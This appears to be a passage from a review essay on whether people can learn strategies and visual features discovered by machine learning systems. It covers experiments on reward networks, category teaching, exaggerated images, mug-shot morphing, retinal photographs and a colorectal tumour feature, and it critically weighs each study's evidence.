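The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 groups all the players were human. In the other 15, trained machines took three of the eight places in the first generation, and all later players were human. People in later generations saw the average scores of five randomly chosen players from the generation before and picked one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which. They watched the chosen player's moves on four networks, copied them and then tried each network themselves. Finally, they solved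 four new networks alone, and their moves served as demonstrations for the next generation.

The kitchen and mortgage experiments lack a test like this last stage, in which the networks were new and nothing on the screen showed the strategy. The comparison is also demanding, because people in the human-only groups had just as many demonstrations to copy.

| | Human-only groups | Groups that began with machines |
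|---|---|---|
| Groups in which someone used the strategy in every later generation | 0 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Groups in which it appeared but did not last through every generation | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Groups in which nobody found it | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only groups discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. Across the later generations, people in the mixed groups scored 309 points more on average than those in the human-only groups. The advantage was 405 points in the generation that could learn from the machines directly and 229 points (95% range 72 to 407) in the last generation, which had watched only people.

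The figure of nine in fifteen counts groups. The researchers counted a strategy as present if the best player in a generation averaged more than 2,000 points, so a group could preserve it even if most members never learned it. The way learners chose whom to learn from made this possible. Each learner saw the scores of five of the eight players in the previous generation. When three of the eight were machines, 55 of the 56 possible sets of five included at least one machine, and 90% of people in the next generation chose to learn from a machine. When only one player knows the strategy, each learner has a 5 in 8 chance of seeing that player's score. The strategy can easily die out at that point, but the next generation can recover as long as one person keeps it.

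### Hard to find, easy to pass on, visibly better

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's strategy to have a lasting effect on how people solve problems. People must be very unlikely to discover the strategy themselves, since otherwise the machine adds nothing. They must be able to learn it and pass it on. Its advantage must also be easy to see, so that learners choose to copy players who use it.

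The reward networks meet all three conditions because the researchers designed them to. In pilot experiments, people found some strategies without help, while others involved long, exact sequences that people could neither learn nor pass on. The final networks lie between these extremes. The researchers also discarded the roughly 9% of networks on which taking the best immediate reward earned more than choosing losses. The experiment therefore shows that machine strategies of this kind can exist, but provides little evidence of how common they are.

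The evidence that each condition matters comes mainly from a computer simulation. Simulated players used a random, a short-sighted or an optimal strategy, and the researchers varied how hard the optimal one was to discover and to copy. Machines, which discovered strategies at 1,000 times the human rate, brought a lasting benefit only when the optimal strategy was hard for people to discover and at most moderately hard to copy. The benefit disappeared if learners copied a random player instead of the most successful one. These results follow from simple assumptions about how strategies spread. An experiment that varied the same three conditions with real people would be a stronger test.

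The kitchen results suggest that the third condition needs qualifying. Having the server cook twice was far better than the alternatives, but players who tried it once and mishandled the rest of the game still got a bad result. In the reward networks, learners could compare finished scores before choosing what to copy. People may therefore notice a strategy's advantage when they see another person's total but miss it on their own first attempt.

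### What each format keeps

| Format | What it keeps of the policy | What learners must supply | Help on screen in the test | What learners could state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | One decision, chosen for its effect on the result | The rest of the plan | Yes | Not a fair test, as they could read the tip |
| Flowchart or instructions | An approximation of the whole search procedure | The meaning of each term, and the final choice | Yes | Not a fair test, as they could read the procedure |
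| Demonstration | The exact moves, in a few cases | The general rule behind them | No | About 30% to 50% described accepting losses |

A demonstration shows its cases in full detail but gives no reasons, so a learner has to notice that the early losses are deliberate. To find out who had noticed, Brinkmann and colleagues asked participants to write down their strategy. Three raters who did not know which group each answer came from checked whether it mentioned accepting losses. Almost nobody in the human-only groups mentioned this, except in the one group that had found the strategy.

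Nobody passed these written answers on, so each generation had to work out the idea again from moves alone. The half or more who did not mention losses probably include both people who had failed to learn the strategy and people who used it without describing it, and the overall percentages can't separate them. The question was also a general one about how they had approached the task, and a player might have answered a direct question about losses correctly. Even so, these learners described their strategy much better than the people in the noughts-and-crosses experiments, where almost nobody could describe one well. Choosing a loss now for a bigger gain later is a familiar idea from ordinary life, and it fits into one sentence.

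Each research group used its own task and policy, so no study has compared the three formats directly. The reward networks would be a good setting for doing so. Researchers could give some learners the sentence "take the losses first", give others a short procedure and show others the machine's games, then test everyone on new networks without help on the screen.

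## Teaching visual categories with examples, altered images and named features

Players of the reward networks need only one instruction, "Take the losses first." A network that tells similar moths apart may not have learned a rule that fits into a sentence, because its answer can depend on many small, unnamed differences in shape and shading. Even a stated rule wouldn't help much if people have to combine features before deciding, as they do with faces that vary in both femininity and anger. Researchers have tried to teach such categories without a rule by choosing which pictures learners see, exaggerating differences in the pictures, and having viewers name what a model responds to.

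All of these methods compete with a much simpler one, which is to show people labelled pictures and let them work it out.

### Labelled pictures alone

Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers to detect…*, taught 14 people with no medical training to spot certain cancers in mammograms. He uses "deep learning" to mean people learning from labelled examples, as a deep network does. No rule or feature in the study came from a network.

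He selected 1,264 mammograms from a public archive. Half showed cancer, and the other half had looked suspicious enough for doctors to call the patient back but turned out to be benign. Participants viewed one mammogram at a time for as long as they liked and said whether it showed cancer. A sound followed each correct answer, and nobody told them what to look for. They trained in blocks of 48 trials until they reached a *d′* of at least 1.35, or about 75% correct, in three consecutive blocks on one day. This took an average of 24.7 blocks, or nearly 1,200 trials, with a range of 12 to 39 blocks.

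All 14 then did significantly better than before on 48 images Hegdé had kept out of training. He reports that his methods' best results are a *d′* of 2.5 to 3, or about 89% to 93% correct. Three participants also had to click on the cancer, and after training their clicks tended to land in the area radiologists had marked.

These results come only from people who reached the required level in training. Everyone who stayed in the experiment trained until they reached it, and the three who left during training were still below it. The cancers were also easy to recognise, with a speckled or clumped look that people can spot without knowing any anatomy. Hegdé says that many breast cancers are subtler.

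People seemed to learn faster with a little help. Eleven others could look at each picture again after answering, with the suspicious area outlined, and they needed only 14.9 blocks on average. But they also had a sharper screen, and Hegdé had not assigned people to the two versions at random. Four more people could also read the radiologists' findings. The paper reports that they needed 10 blocks on average, which can't be right if individuals needed between 9 and 22, as it also reports.

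A feature from a network has to improve on learning from examples alone. It could raise the level people eventually reach or get them to the same level in fewer trials. An experiment with a short training session can't distinguish these benefits, even with an examples-only control.

### Choosing the examples

In *machine teaching*, researchers start with a model of the learner and a category they want learned, and then search for the training set that will leave this learner with the fewest errors. In symbols, they look for the training set *D* that minimises:

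loss(*D*) + effort(*D*)

The loss is the learner's expected error rate on new cases. The effort is a penalty that researchers can use, for example, to rule out very large training sets. The best training set depends on the learner, so a teacher with the wrong model of people may choose examples that suit a computer rather than a person.

In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014), Patil, Kopeć and colleagues worked out how best to teach people a simple task, sorting horizontal lines into two categories by length. Longer lines usually belonged to one category and shorter lines to the other, but the categories overlapped, so even a perfect learner would get 21.6% of cases wrong.

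Their modelled learner compares a new line with the examples in memory. Examples of similar length count for more, and the learner adds up the similarities for each category, plus a constant for irrelevant memories. If *L* and *S* are the totals for the long and short categories, then:

P(learner answers "long") = *L*^γ / (*L*^γ + *S*^γ)

The exponent γ determines how reliably the learner chooses the category with the larger total. If *L* is 10% larger than *S*, a learner with γ = 4.8 answers "long" 61% of the time, and one with γ = 48 does so 99% of the time. Patil and colleagues got the lower value by fitting the model to people's answers in an earlier experiment. It represents someone who can recall only a few examples when making a decision, while the higher value represents a learner with practically unlimited recall.

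| The 20 training examples | Predicted errors, limited recall | Predicted errors, unlimited recall |
|---|---|---|
| Two bunches far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread outward from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two bunches close to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random lines, with the overlap left in | 33.2% | 26.2% |

A learner with limited recall does best with an idealised training set, which contains only clearly short and clearly long lines. The learner then seldom recalls an example from the wrong category. With unlimited recall, only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and the first three sets in the table work equally well.

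The researchers then randomly assigned 600 online participants to the four sets and tested everyone on 60 lines without feedback. People who had trained on the distant bunches or the spread-out lines did best, followed by those who had seen random lines, and then those who had trained on bunches close to the boundary. Only the model with limited recall predicts this order. Nearly everyone (97%) could tell which of the two borderline lines was longer when they saw them side by side, so the difficulty probably lay in remembering them.

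However, the set that the teaching algorithm chose for people was no better than the spread-out set. The predicted difference between them was less than two percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The comparison with random lines is also biased towards the designed sets, because the random group sometimes saw similar lines with contradictory labels. This can't explain why people did so badly with the borderline bunches, whose labels were always consistent.

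The category in this experiment did not come from a vision model, and the lines differed in only one relevant way. Choosing photographs by the same method requires knowing which ones look alike to the learner. In *Visual Knowledge Tracing*, Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha (2022) point out that many teaching algorithms fix a set of visual features before teaching starts, although people may change what they pay attention to as they learn. They trained networks to predict a learner's next answer from earlier ones, using images of butterflies, retinal scans and invented objects. These networks predicted answers better than networks that treated the learner as unchanging. The study did not use the predictions to teach anyone, so it shows only that learners can be modelled more accurately.

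### Exaggerating the differences

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a network to choose and alter images. Changes too small for people to notice can completely change an ordinary image classifier's output, so they trained *robust* networks, which learn from images that an algorithm has altered to cause errors. When an algorithm changes a picture to raise a robust network's score for "frog", the picture tends to look more like a frog to people too.

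The network's raw score for the correct category serves as a measure of how easy an image is. Talbot and colleagues tested this by showing people photographs of 16 kinds of animal, each photograph for 17 milliseconds. The score predicted, with an AUC of 0.72, whether a person would identify the animal correctly.

To exaggerate an image *x*, an algorithm searches for the change in its pixels, δ, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

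(score of *x* + δ for the correct category) − (average score of *x* + δ for the other categories)

A limit on the overall size of δ keeps the change small. A test with the animals used only the first of the two terms, and exaggeration raised people's accuracy from 75% to as much as 84%. Standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect.

The teaching method, L-WISE, combines the two uses of the score over 128 training trials in eight blocks. In each trial, learners say which category an image belongs to and then see the right answer. In the first block, they see only images from the easiest 10% of each category, with the strongest exaggeration. After each block, the difficulty limit rises by 15 percentage points and the limit on exaggeration falls by half. In the last two blocks, the images are unaltered and can be of any difficulty. The test uses 40 new, unaltered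 images chosen at random.

Online participants learned to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign from precancerous colon tissue. Most experimental groups had about 30 people. In most of the experiments, the categories had meaningless Greek names, so nobody could guess from a word like "melanoma" what to look for. Test accuracy for moths was 60% with L-WISE and 47% in a control group that saw random, unaltered images. For skin lesions, it was 47% with L-WISE and 38% in the control group.

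Talbot and colleagues report improvements across the three tasks ranging from 33% on colon tissue to 72%, measured as relative gains in the margin above guessing. With four moths, guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a rise from 47% to 60% increased the margin from 22 points to 35.

Training took 20% to 23% less time. People answered more quickly, probably in part because the pictures were easier. Everyone did the same number of trials, so the shorter time doesn't mean that people needed fewer pictures.

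Further groups received only part of the method:

| Training images | Moths: accuracy | Moths: minutes | Skin: accuracy | Skin: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered (control) | 47% | 14.0 | 38% | 13.5 |
| Exaggerated less and less | 58% | 11.8 | 45% | 13.1 |
| Same exaggeration, shuffled | 53% | 15.1 | 39% | 13.3 |
| Unaltered, from easy to hard | 49% | 13.9 | 44% | 11.5 |
| Same selection, shuffled | 58% | 12.6 | 45% | 11.0 |
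| Full L-WISE | 60% | 11.1 | 47% | 10.5 |

The full method did not produce significantly higher accuracy than fading exaggeration alone or a shuffled selection of easier photographs. Going from easy to hard mattered for the exaggerated images but not for the unaltered ones. With moths, the shuffled selection led to significantly higher accuracy than the ordered one. Spiering and Ashby found that starting with hard examples can help when people must combine features, which is another reason not to assume that lessons should always start with the easiest cases.

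### A new feature, or an old one noticed sooner?

The learners' better results on unaltered photographs show that they had learned something useful about the categories, but it's less clear that they had learned something new that came from the network. Exaggeration enlarged the dots on one moth's wings and made the borders of a melanoma more irregular, and specialists already describe both features. It may also have removed distractions. In one animal picture, it blurred or nearly erased some buffalo standing behind an antelope.

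The best evidence that people simply noticed existing features sooner comes from the groups that saw easier photographs. Although a network only selected these photographs and did not alter them, they raised accuracy about as much as exaggeration did. Selecting easier photographs is similar to using the idealised lines, because it leaves out confusing cases early on.

The control group also had little chance to catch up. It trained for 128 trials, while Hegdé's fastest learner needed 576 to reach his standard. The tasks differ, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people can keep improving well beyond 128 trials. If the control group trained until it stopped improving and still scored lower, people would have learned something from the network that they don't pick up from labels. Otherwise, L-WISE would be a faster way to learn the same thing. Researchers could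 also edit the wing dots out of the test photographs and see whether L-WISE learners lose more accuracy than equally accurate people from the control group.

Exaggeration can also teach people too narrow a version of a category. Talbot and colleagues note that benign moles tend to become smooth, uniform blobs when their pictures are strongly altered. This makes the contrast with melanoma clear but hides how varied real moles are. Most pictures in the skin collection show pale skin, and exaggerating a melanoma might make it look even more like a typical melanoma on pale skin. The held-out images came from the same collection, so good test scores wouldn't reveal this problem.

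### Getting viewers to name the feature

People who learn from altered images may not be able to tell anyone else what they learned. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, altered images to have viewers describe them. They studied judges in North Carolina who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. A network that received only the mug shot predicted these decisions with an AUC of 0.625. People who saw pairs of real mug shots and guessed which defendant the judge had detained were right only 51.4% of the time, despite feedback and a bonus for correct answers. The defendants in each pair matched in gender, race and approximate age, which made the people's task harder than the network's.

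The researchers could have highlighted the pixels that most affect the network's prediction. They tried this with a network that predicts age, and the highlights covered almost the whole face. Highlights also can't show whether a feature should be larger or smaller. The researchers therefore developed a procedure for changing the face itself, or *morphing* it:

1. Train a network to predict the judge's decision from the mug shot.
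2. Train a second system to generate realistic mug shots of people who don't exist. Without it, changing pixels to raise the prediction produces images that no longer look like faces.
3. Take one of these invented faces and change it gradually so that the predicted chance of detention rises, while keeping it realistic. In one example, the prediction goes from 13% to 41%.
4. Show viewers pairs of such faces, ask which person the judge would detain, and tell them the answer.
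5. Ask the viewers to describe the difference, and have assistants group similar descriptions.
6. Have other people rate real mug shots for the feature that viewers named, and check whether the ratings are related to the network's predictions.

Ludwig and Mullainathan had strangers describe the morphed faces because researchers might read their own ideas into them. They first tested the procedure on age, where they knew the right answer. Viewers picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of the descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

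For detention, 54 viewers each saw 50 pairs. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them named something to do with grooming, such as a tidy or scruffy appearance. Another 343 people then rated 32,881 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. The network's predicted chance of detention fell by 1.7 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in grooming.

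To find a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on detained and released defendants who matched in grooming and skin tone. They made new morphs with it and showed them to 52 people. About 22% of the comments described a heavier or fuller face, and ratings of real mug shots again confirmed the link. Judges released both better-groomed and fuller-faced defendants more often.

The 67% figure measures how well viewers learned to predict the network. No judge had ruled on the invented faces, so the "right answer" was whichever face had the higher predicted chance of detention. The morphs also exaggerate the relevant difference and remove most others, so we can't tell from the score whether these viewers would have beaten 51.4% on real mug shots. The ratings in step 6 show that the named features exist in real photographs, but not that the viewers could use them there.

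### How much of the model the names recover

Ratings of the two named features, grooming and facial fullness, together explain only about 6% of the variation in the network's predictions. Adding gender, age, skin tone and other known features raises this to 27%, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The named features do better at predicting judges' decisions. The two ratings together have an AUC of 0.553, compared with 0.625 for the network, so they capture about two-fifths of the network's advantage over guessing. But each photograph's score averages the opinions of roughly 11 raters, and two raters' grooming scores for the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14. A learner who relied on her own impression of grooming would probably recover less of that advantage, although some of the disagreement may mean that people used the nine-point scale differently.

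Even a perfectly learned rule of this kind would only help someone predict what judges do, not decide who should be jailed. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges' responses to faces reflect mistakes about risk. If they are right, a judge who knew about the rule could try to correct for those mistakes, but following it would repeat them.

To find out whether people who work with these decisions had already noticed the features, the researchers also asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base detention on. Apart from race, nobody mentioned the defendant's appearance. After looking at pairs of real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a full face.

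Yet the staff forecast the judges' decisions about as well as the network did. Across 360 forecasts, their guesses had an AUC of 0.572, compared with 0.576 for the network on the same cases. Combining the guesses with the network's predictions raised the AUC to 0.607. If both had relied on the same information, combining them would have added almost nothing, so the staff seem to have used information about faces and judges that the network didn't, and vice versa. The sample is small. Nobody taught the staff the two named features and then retested them, so we don't know whether they could have added the network's information to their own.

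## Training eye doctors, pathologists and lay people on the same machine-found features

Two groups of medical researchers went further than the mug-shot study by teaching professionals features that a network had helped to uncover. In Vancouver, eye doctors and lay people learned the same differences between men's and women's eyes and took the same tests. Google researchers and their partners in Austria and Italy taught pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue, to recognise a pattern in bowel tumours, then checked whether the pathologists' judgements were related to how long patients lived.

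### Five differences between men's and women's eyes

Neural networks can tell whether a patient is a man or a woman from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which doctors can't do. One network trained on about 1.8 million photographs reached an AUC of 0.97. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to identify the features such a network uses and teach them to doctors. The task has little clinical use, but most collections of medical images record the patient's sex, so the researchers had plenty of photographs with known answers.

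They trained their own network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, a small number for this kind of task. Its AUC on new photographs was 0.728 for patients at a Vancouver hospital and 0.658 for a public collection of images from many different cameras.

The researchers then made heat maps of the regions that most affected the network's output, which were mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Heat maps can't show which features of the vessels matter, so the researchers also used an algorithm to alter photographs to strengthen the network's response for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc, while the disc faded in the "female" versions.

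Delavari and colleagues used these pictures only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches, and tested them by measuring 100 photographs the network had never seen. Nine hypotheses passed. The researchers retested those on another 400 photographs, with a correction for the number of tests, and five passed again. (The table for the first round actually shows ten significant results. The text counts vessel coverage around the centre of vision among the nine, but the second round tested coverage of the whole retina instead.)

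The effect sizes below are differences between the averages for men and women, in standard deviations. The last column is calculated from the second round, using the formula that converts *d′* into forced-choice accuracy.

| In men's eyes | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Accuracy from this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels branch or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | 58% |
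| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 58% |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 57% |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | 56% |
| More vessels in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | 55% |

Every effect shrank in the second round, most of them by a lot. This is normal when researchers keep only the hypotheses that did well in a small sample, because some of them did well by luck. The remaining differences are slight. Men averaged 349 branching points and end points and women averaged 333, with a standard deviation of about 55 within each sex.

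The evidence for the last two features in the table is weaker than for the others. The published *p*-values match one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. This is defensible because each hypothesis named a direction, but with two-sided tests the adjusted *p*-values for total length and the upper quarter would be about 0.09 and 0.10, and only three features would remain significant. The 500 photographs also appear to come from 367 patients, so some patients contributed more than one. Tests that treat every photograph as independent will therefore overstate the certainty of the results.

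### A 15-minute lesson

The researchers recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Participants first completed 100 trials without feedback. In each trial, they saw a man's retina beside a woman's and had to pick the man's. They then watched a short presentation that described and illustrated the differences, and practised on 50 pairs with the right answer highlighted after each choice. The presentation and practice took about 15 minutes. Participants then completed another 100 trials without feedback.

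| | Ophthalmologists | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| During practice | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| After the lesson | 65.9% | 66.2% |

Neither group did significantly better than guessing at first, and both improved by about 14 points. Familiarity with the test is unlikely to explain such a large gain, because people had no feedback in the first test and could not have learned the answers from it. The paper gives the ophthalmologists' improvement as more than 2.6 standard deviations, but this figure is so large mainly because people's scores varied little. If participants with the same ability had judged one photograph at a time, they would have been only about 61% accurate.

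No group practised on the 50 labelled pairs without the presentation, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In the mug-shot study, people who practised on real photographs with feedback stayed close to chance, which suggests that 50 pairs alone might not have taught much, but eyes may be easier to learn from than faces. The experiment also had no delayed test.

### Can five slight differences produce 66%?

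Each feature on its own supports an accuracy of only 55% to 58%. If the five were independent, a viewer could combine them to get an effect size equal to the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.55

In a forced choice, that gives a score of about 65%. Participants scored about 66%, slightly better than someone would by measuring all five features exactly and weighting them perfectly. It's hard to believe that people did this by eye after 15 minutes.

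The features almost certainly overlap, too. Branching points, branches and total length are all measured from the same tracing of the vessels, and an eye with more of one will usually have more of the others. If the four vessel measures act as a single feature with an effect size of 0.30, the expected accuracy from combining it with the dark ring is only 61%.

Participants may have learned further cues during practice, either from the pairs themselves or because the presentation had shown them which parts of the eye to look at. Someone told to look for prominent vessels might judge their thickness or contrast, which the researchers did not measure directly. The test photographs may also have shown larger differences than average. With 100 pairs, luck in the choice of photographs could shift the result by several points, and the effect sizes are uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction.

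The practice scores support the idea that photographs differed in difficulty. An accuracy of 80% requires a *d′* of about 1.2, more than twice what the five features provide in the 400 photographs. The main article does not identify the photographs used in practice or in the tests, but the practice pairs may have come from the first 100 photographs and the test pairs from the other 400. If men and women were equally represented, the first 100 would make exactly 50 pairs, the number in the practice session, and the other 400 would make 200 pairs, enough for two tests of 100. Counting vessel branches alone would give an accuracy of about 78% in the first 100 photographs, which would explain why people did so much better in practice.

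This is only a guess, but if it's right, the test used the same photographs that the researchers had used to decide which features to keep, which would have favoured the rule. Measuring the five features in each test pair would show how much participants relied on them. If people still chose correctly when the features pointed to the wrong photograph, they must have been using something else.

The participants tested by Delavari and colleagues scored 16 points above chance. That equals the network's margin over chance on the public collection, which fits the researchers' statement that people performed on a par with the network, and the idea that people learned everything the researchers had extracted from it. But 16 points is about 70% of the network's margin on the Vancouver photographs, and a third of the margin of the network trained on 1.8 million photographs. Retinal photographs contain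 much more information about sex than these participants learned to use.

### Why the doctors did no better

After the lesson, lay people scored on average 0.3 points higher than ophthalmologists. The 95% range for this difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 1.8 points in the ophthalmologists' favour to 2.3 points in the lay people's, so a large advantage for either group on these photographs is unlikely. The two groups' improvements are harder to compare because scores on the first test also vary by chance. The 95% range for the difference in improvement is roughly four points either way.

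Delavari and colleagues conclude that years of reading retinal photographs gave the doctors no advantage. They compare the result to chick sexing and suggest that finding the right feature may be harder than learning to apply it.

Both groups may also have reached the limit of what the features could do. If an ideal observer could get only about 65% from them, a faster learner could hardly score much higher than the others. The spread of the scores fits this explanation. If everyone had a 66% chance of getting each pair right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.7 points, but it was 4.0 for the doctors and 3.7 for the lay people. Scores can vary this little when some pairs are easy for almost everyone and others mislead almost everyone. The spread therefore gives no sign that some participants learned better than others, whatever their profession.

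This would also explain why participants' scores on a general test of visual ability had almost no correlation with how much they improved at judging eyes (−0.08 for doctors and 0.10 for lay people). In that test, they memorised six invented objects and later picked them out from similar ones. If the final scores for judging eyes contain hardly any real differences between people, no measure of ability could predict them well.

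The only significant difference between the groups appeared during practice, when lay people scored 5.9 points higher (*p* = 0.036). The evidence for this difference is weak, because the 95% interval runs from less than half a point to more than 11 and the difference was gone by the final test. If it is real, the doctors may have been slower to stop looking for signs of disease.

The task was also new to both groups. Ophthalmologists don't normally try to determine a patient's sex from the retina, so they had no method of their own for the lesson to improve or contradict. The photographs showed only healthy eyes, which made their medical knowledge even less useful. The experiment is good evidence that professionals can learn an unfamiliar visual distinction about as well as lay people, but it doesn't show what happens when professionals are taught a machine's rule for a task they already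 do well.

### A pattern in bowel tumours

Pathologists already judge how dangerous a bowel tumour is by recording how deeply it has grown, how abnormal its cells look and whether it has reached the lymph nodes. Spread to the nodes distinguishes stage III cancer from stage II. But patients at the same stage can fare very differently, and doctors struggle to identify the minority of stage II patients whom chemotherapy would help.

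In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a system on images of tumour tissue and survival records to predict which patients would die of their cancer, without specifying which features it should use. They tested it on two groups of patients not used in training, one from the same years as the training cases and one from later years. Its AUCs for predicting death from the cancer within five years were 0.698 and 0.686. Nine standard measures, such as the patient's age and the tumour's grade, explained only 18% of the variation in its scores.

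To find out what else the system used, the researchers divided the tissue images into square patches about half a millimetre wide. They ran the patches through a different network, trained on ordinary photographs to detect whether two images look alike. This network converted each patch into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar patches. A clustering algorithm then sorted 100,000 patches into 200 groups. The researchers calculated the percentage of each patient's tumour patches in each group and tested how well these percentages predicted the survival system's scores.

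All 200 groups together explained 73% of the variation in one set of test cases and 80% in the other. Ten groups alone explained 57% and 61%. Patches in one group had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest group. Pathologists who examined the highest-scoring group saw small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named this pattern the *tumour-adipose feature*, or TAF, because adipose tissue is fat.

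The percentage of a tumour's patches that showed TAF predicted death from the cancer with an AUC of 0.661 in the first set and 0.682 in the second. This was 81% and 98% of the full system's advantage over guessing. A single feature therefore retained most of the system's predictive power, as in the earlier example where one strong cue outweighs several weak ones. An algorithm measured the feature in this analysis, so the next question was whether people could recognise it.

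### Recognising the feature in small patches

Five people studied 50 patches that the algorithm had labelled as TAF. Half were the most typical examples, and the rest were a random selection that showed how much TAF patches vary. The five then practised on 50 more patches, with the algorithm's labels as feedback, and took a test on 200 new patches, half of them TAF.

The two pathologists agreed with the algorithm on 87.0% and 90.5% of the test patches, and the three non-pathologists on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. All five were among the paper's authors, and the non-pathologists included its first two authors, one of whom has a medical degree, so these scores do not show that lay people outperformed experts. With so few people, the gap could also reflect individual differences unrelated to profession.

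The pathologists were scored against the algorithm's answers, so their "mistakes" may not have been mistakes about the tissue. The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either agreed with the algorithm. Calculating from the percentages, one disagreed with the algorithm on 26 patches and the other on 19, but they disagreed with each other on only 13. So they must have given the same answer as each other, and a different one from the algorithm, on 16 patches. If their disagreements with the algorithm had been unrelated, we would expect an overlap of only two or three.

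The pathologists had apparently formed a shared idea of the feature that differed slightly from the algorithm's grouping. The algorithm groups patches by general visual similarity, so it may have included some that don't show tumour cells near fat. A pathologist who applied the shared idea correctly to those patches could lower her score. The patch test measures how closely answers match the algorithm's grouping, so it can't show whether the pathologists' version of the feature predicts survival better or worse than the algorithm's.

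The study also had no test before training. Pathologists know what fat and tumour cells look like, so they might have scored well after hearing only the feature's name. The study shows that people could identify TAF after training, but not how much the training improved their scores.

### Looking for the feature in whole tumours

Judging a patch is much easier than examining a patient's slides. For each patch, a network had already located the tumour, and only a yes or no was needed. With whole slides, a pathologist has to find the tumour, look for the feature throughout it and decide how much there is. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pathologists could do this at an Italian hospital that was not involved in discovering TAF.

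Two specialists, with eight and 12 years' experience of digestive-system pathology, studied the original patches and pictures of the feature at several magnifications. They practised on cases from their own hospital to agree on how to grade it. They then examined slides from 258 patients under ordinary microscopes, without knowing how long the patients had lived. Each specialist graded TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread, and they then discussed the cases they disagreed on.

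The two specialists' first grades matched in 72% of cases. When asked only whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both answered "no" for most patients. The κ statistic, which corrects for this, was 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. L'Imperio and colleagues note that published κ values for lymphovascular invasion, an established warning sign, are as low as 0.23 to 0.28. But the two specialists worked at the same hospital and had practised together, so pathologists at different hospitals may agree less often.

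The specialists found widespread TAF in 63 patients. Of these patients, 40% died within two years of the start of follow-up, compared with 16% of the other 195. After adjusting for the cancer's stage, the death rate of patients with widespread TAF was 1.87 times that of patients with none (95% range 1.23 to 2.85). The result changed little when the researchers also adjusted for age, tumour grade and several other measures.

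Smaller amounts of TAF made no clear difference to survival. In the planned main analysis, patients in the "several places" and "widespread" categories together had a death rate 1.55 times as high as the remaining patients. The same comparison was not statistically significant for deaths from the cancer itself, but the study recorded only 36 such deaths, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Widespread TAF was associated with cancer deaths as well, but the estimate is imprecise.

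Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes this work as, to the company's knowledge, the first demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The Italian study supports the claim that pathologists can learn this feature and that their grades carry information about survival. But the pathologists did not predict survival with and without TAF, or recommend treatment, so we don't know whether learning the feature would improve their decisions.

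### Seeing a feature and predicting an outcome

The tests for the eyes and the tumours measured different things, so the scores of 66% and about 90% don't show that the tumour rule was much easier to learn.

| Test | What people judged | What their answers were compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | Which of two eyes belongs to a man | The patient's recorded sex | 66% correct in both groups |
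| Tumour patches | Whether one patch shows TAF | The algorithm's label | 87.0% to 95.5% agreement |
| Whole tumours | How much TAF the slides show | The other specialist's grade, and survival | 72% agreement, and a higher death rate with widespread TAF |

The participants who looked at retinas had to recognise the features and use them to predict sex. Even with perfect recognition, they would have given many wrong answers, because the features are only slightly more common or pronounced in one sex. Participants in the patch test only had to recognise the feature.

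TAF predicts death with an AUC of 0.661 to 0.682. This means that someone who measured the feature as exactly as the algorithm would pick the patient who died of the cancer in 66% to 68% of pairs, about the same accuracy as the people who judged retinas. The tumour rule is easier to see than the retinal one, but its predictions aren't much more accurate.

The Italian specialists' grades probably predict less well than that. If we compared patients only by whether the specialists judged TAF to be widespread, and tossed a coin to break ties, the published survival figures imply that we would correctly pick the patient who died within four years in about 59% of pairs. This isn't a fair comparison with the algorithm, because it counts deaths from every cause and ignores differences between the lower grades. But it does show that a 90% agreement rate can go with much lower accuracy in predicting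 what happens to a patient.

Nobody in the tumour study taught lay people to grade whole slides, so it also lacks the comparison between lay people and experts that makes the retinal experiment useful. Lay people might recognise a patch with cells next to fat and still fail to find the tumour on a slide, or mistake normal glands for cancer. They could start from the same point as doctors with retinas, but grading TAF in a whole tumour depends on skills that pathologists already have.

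### Pathologists found it too

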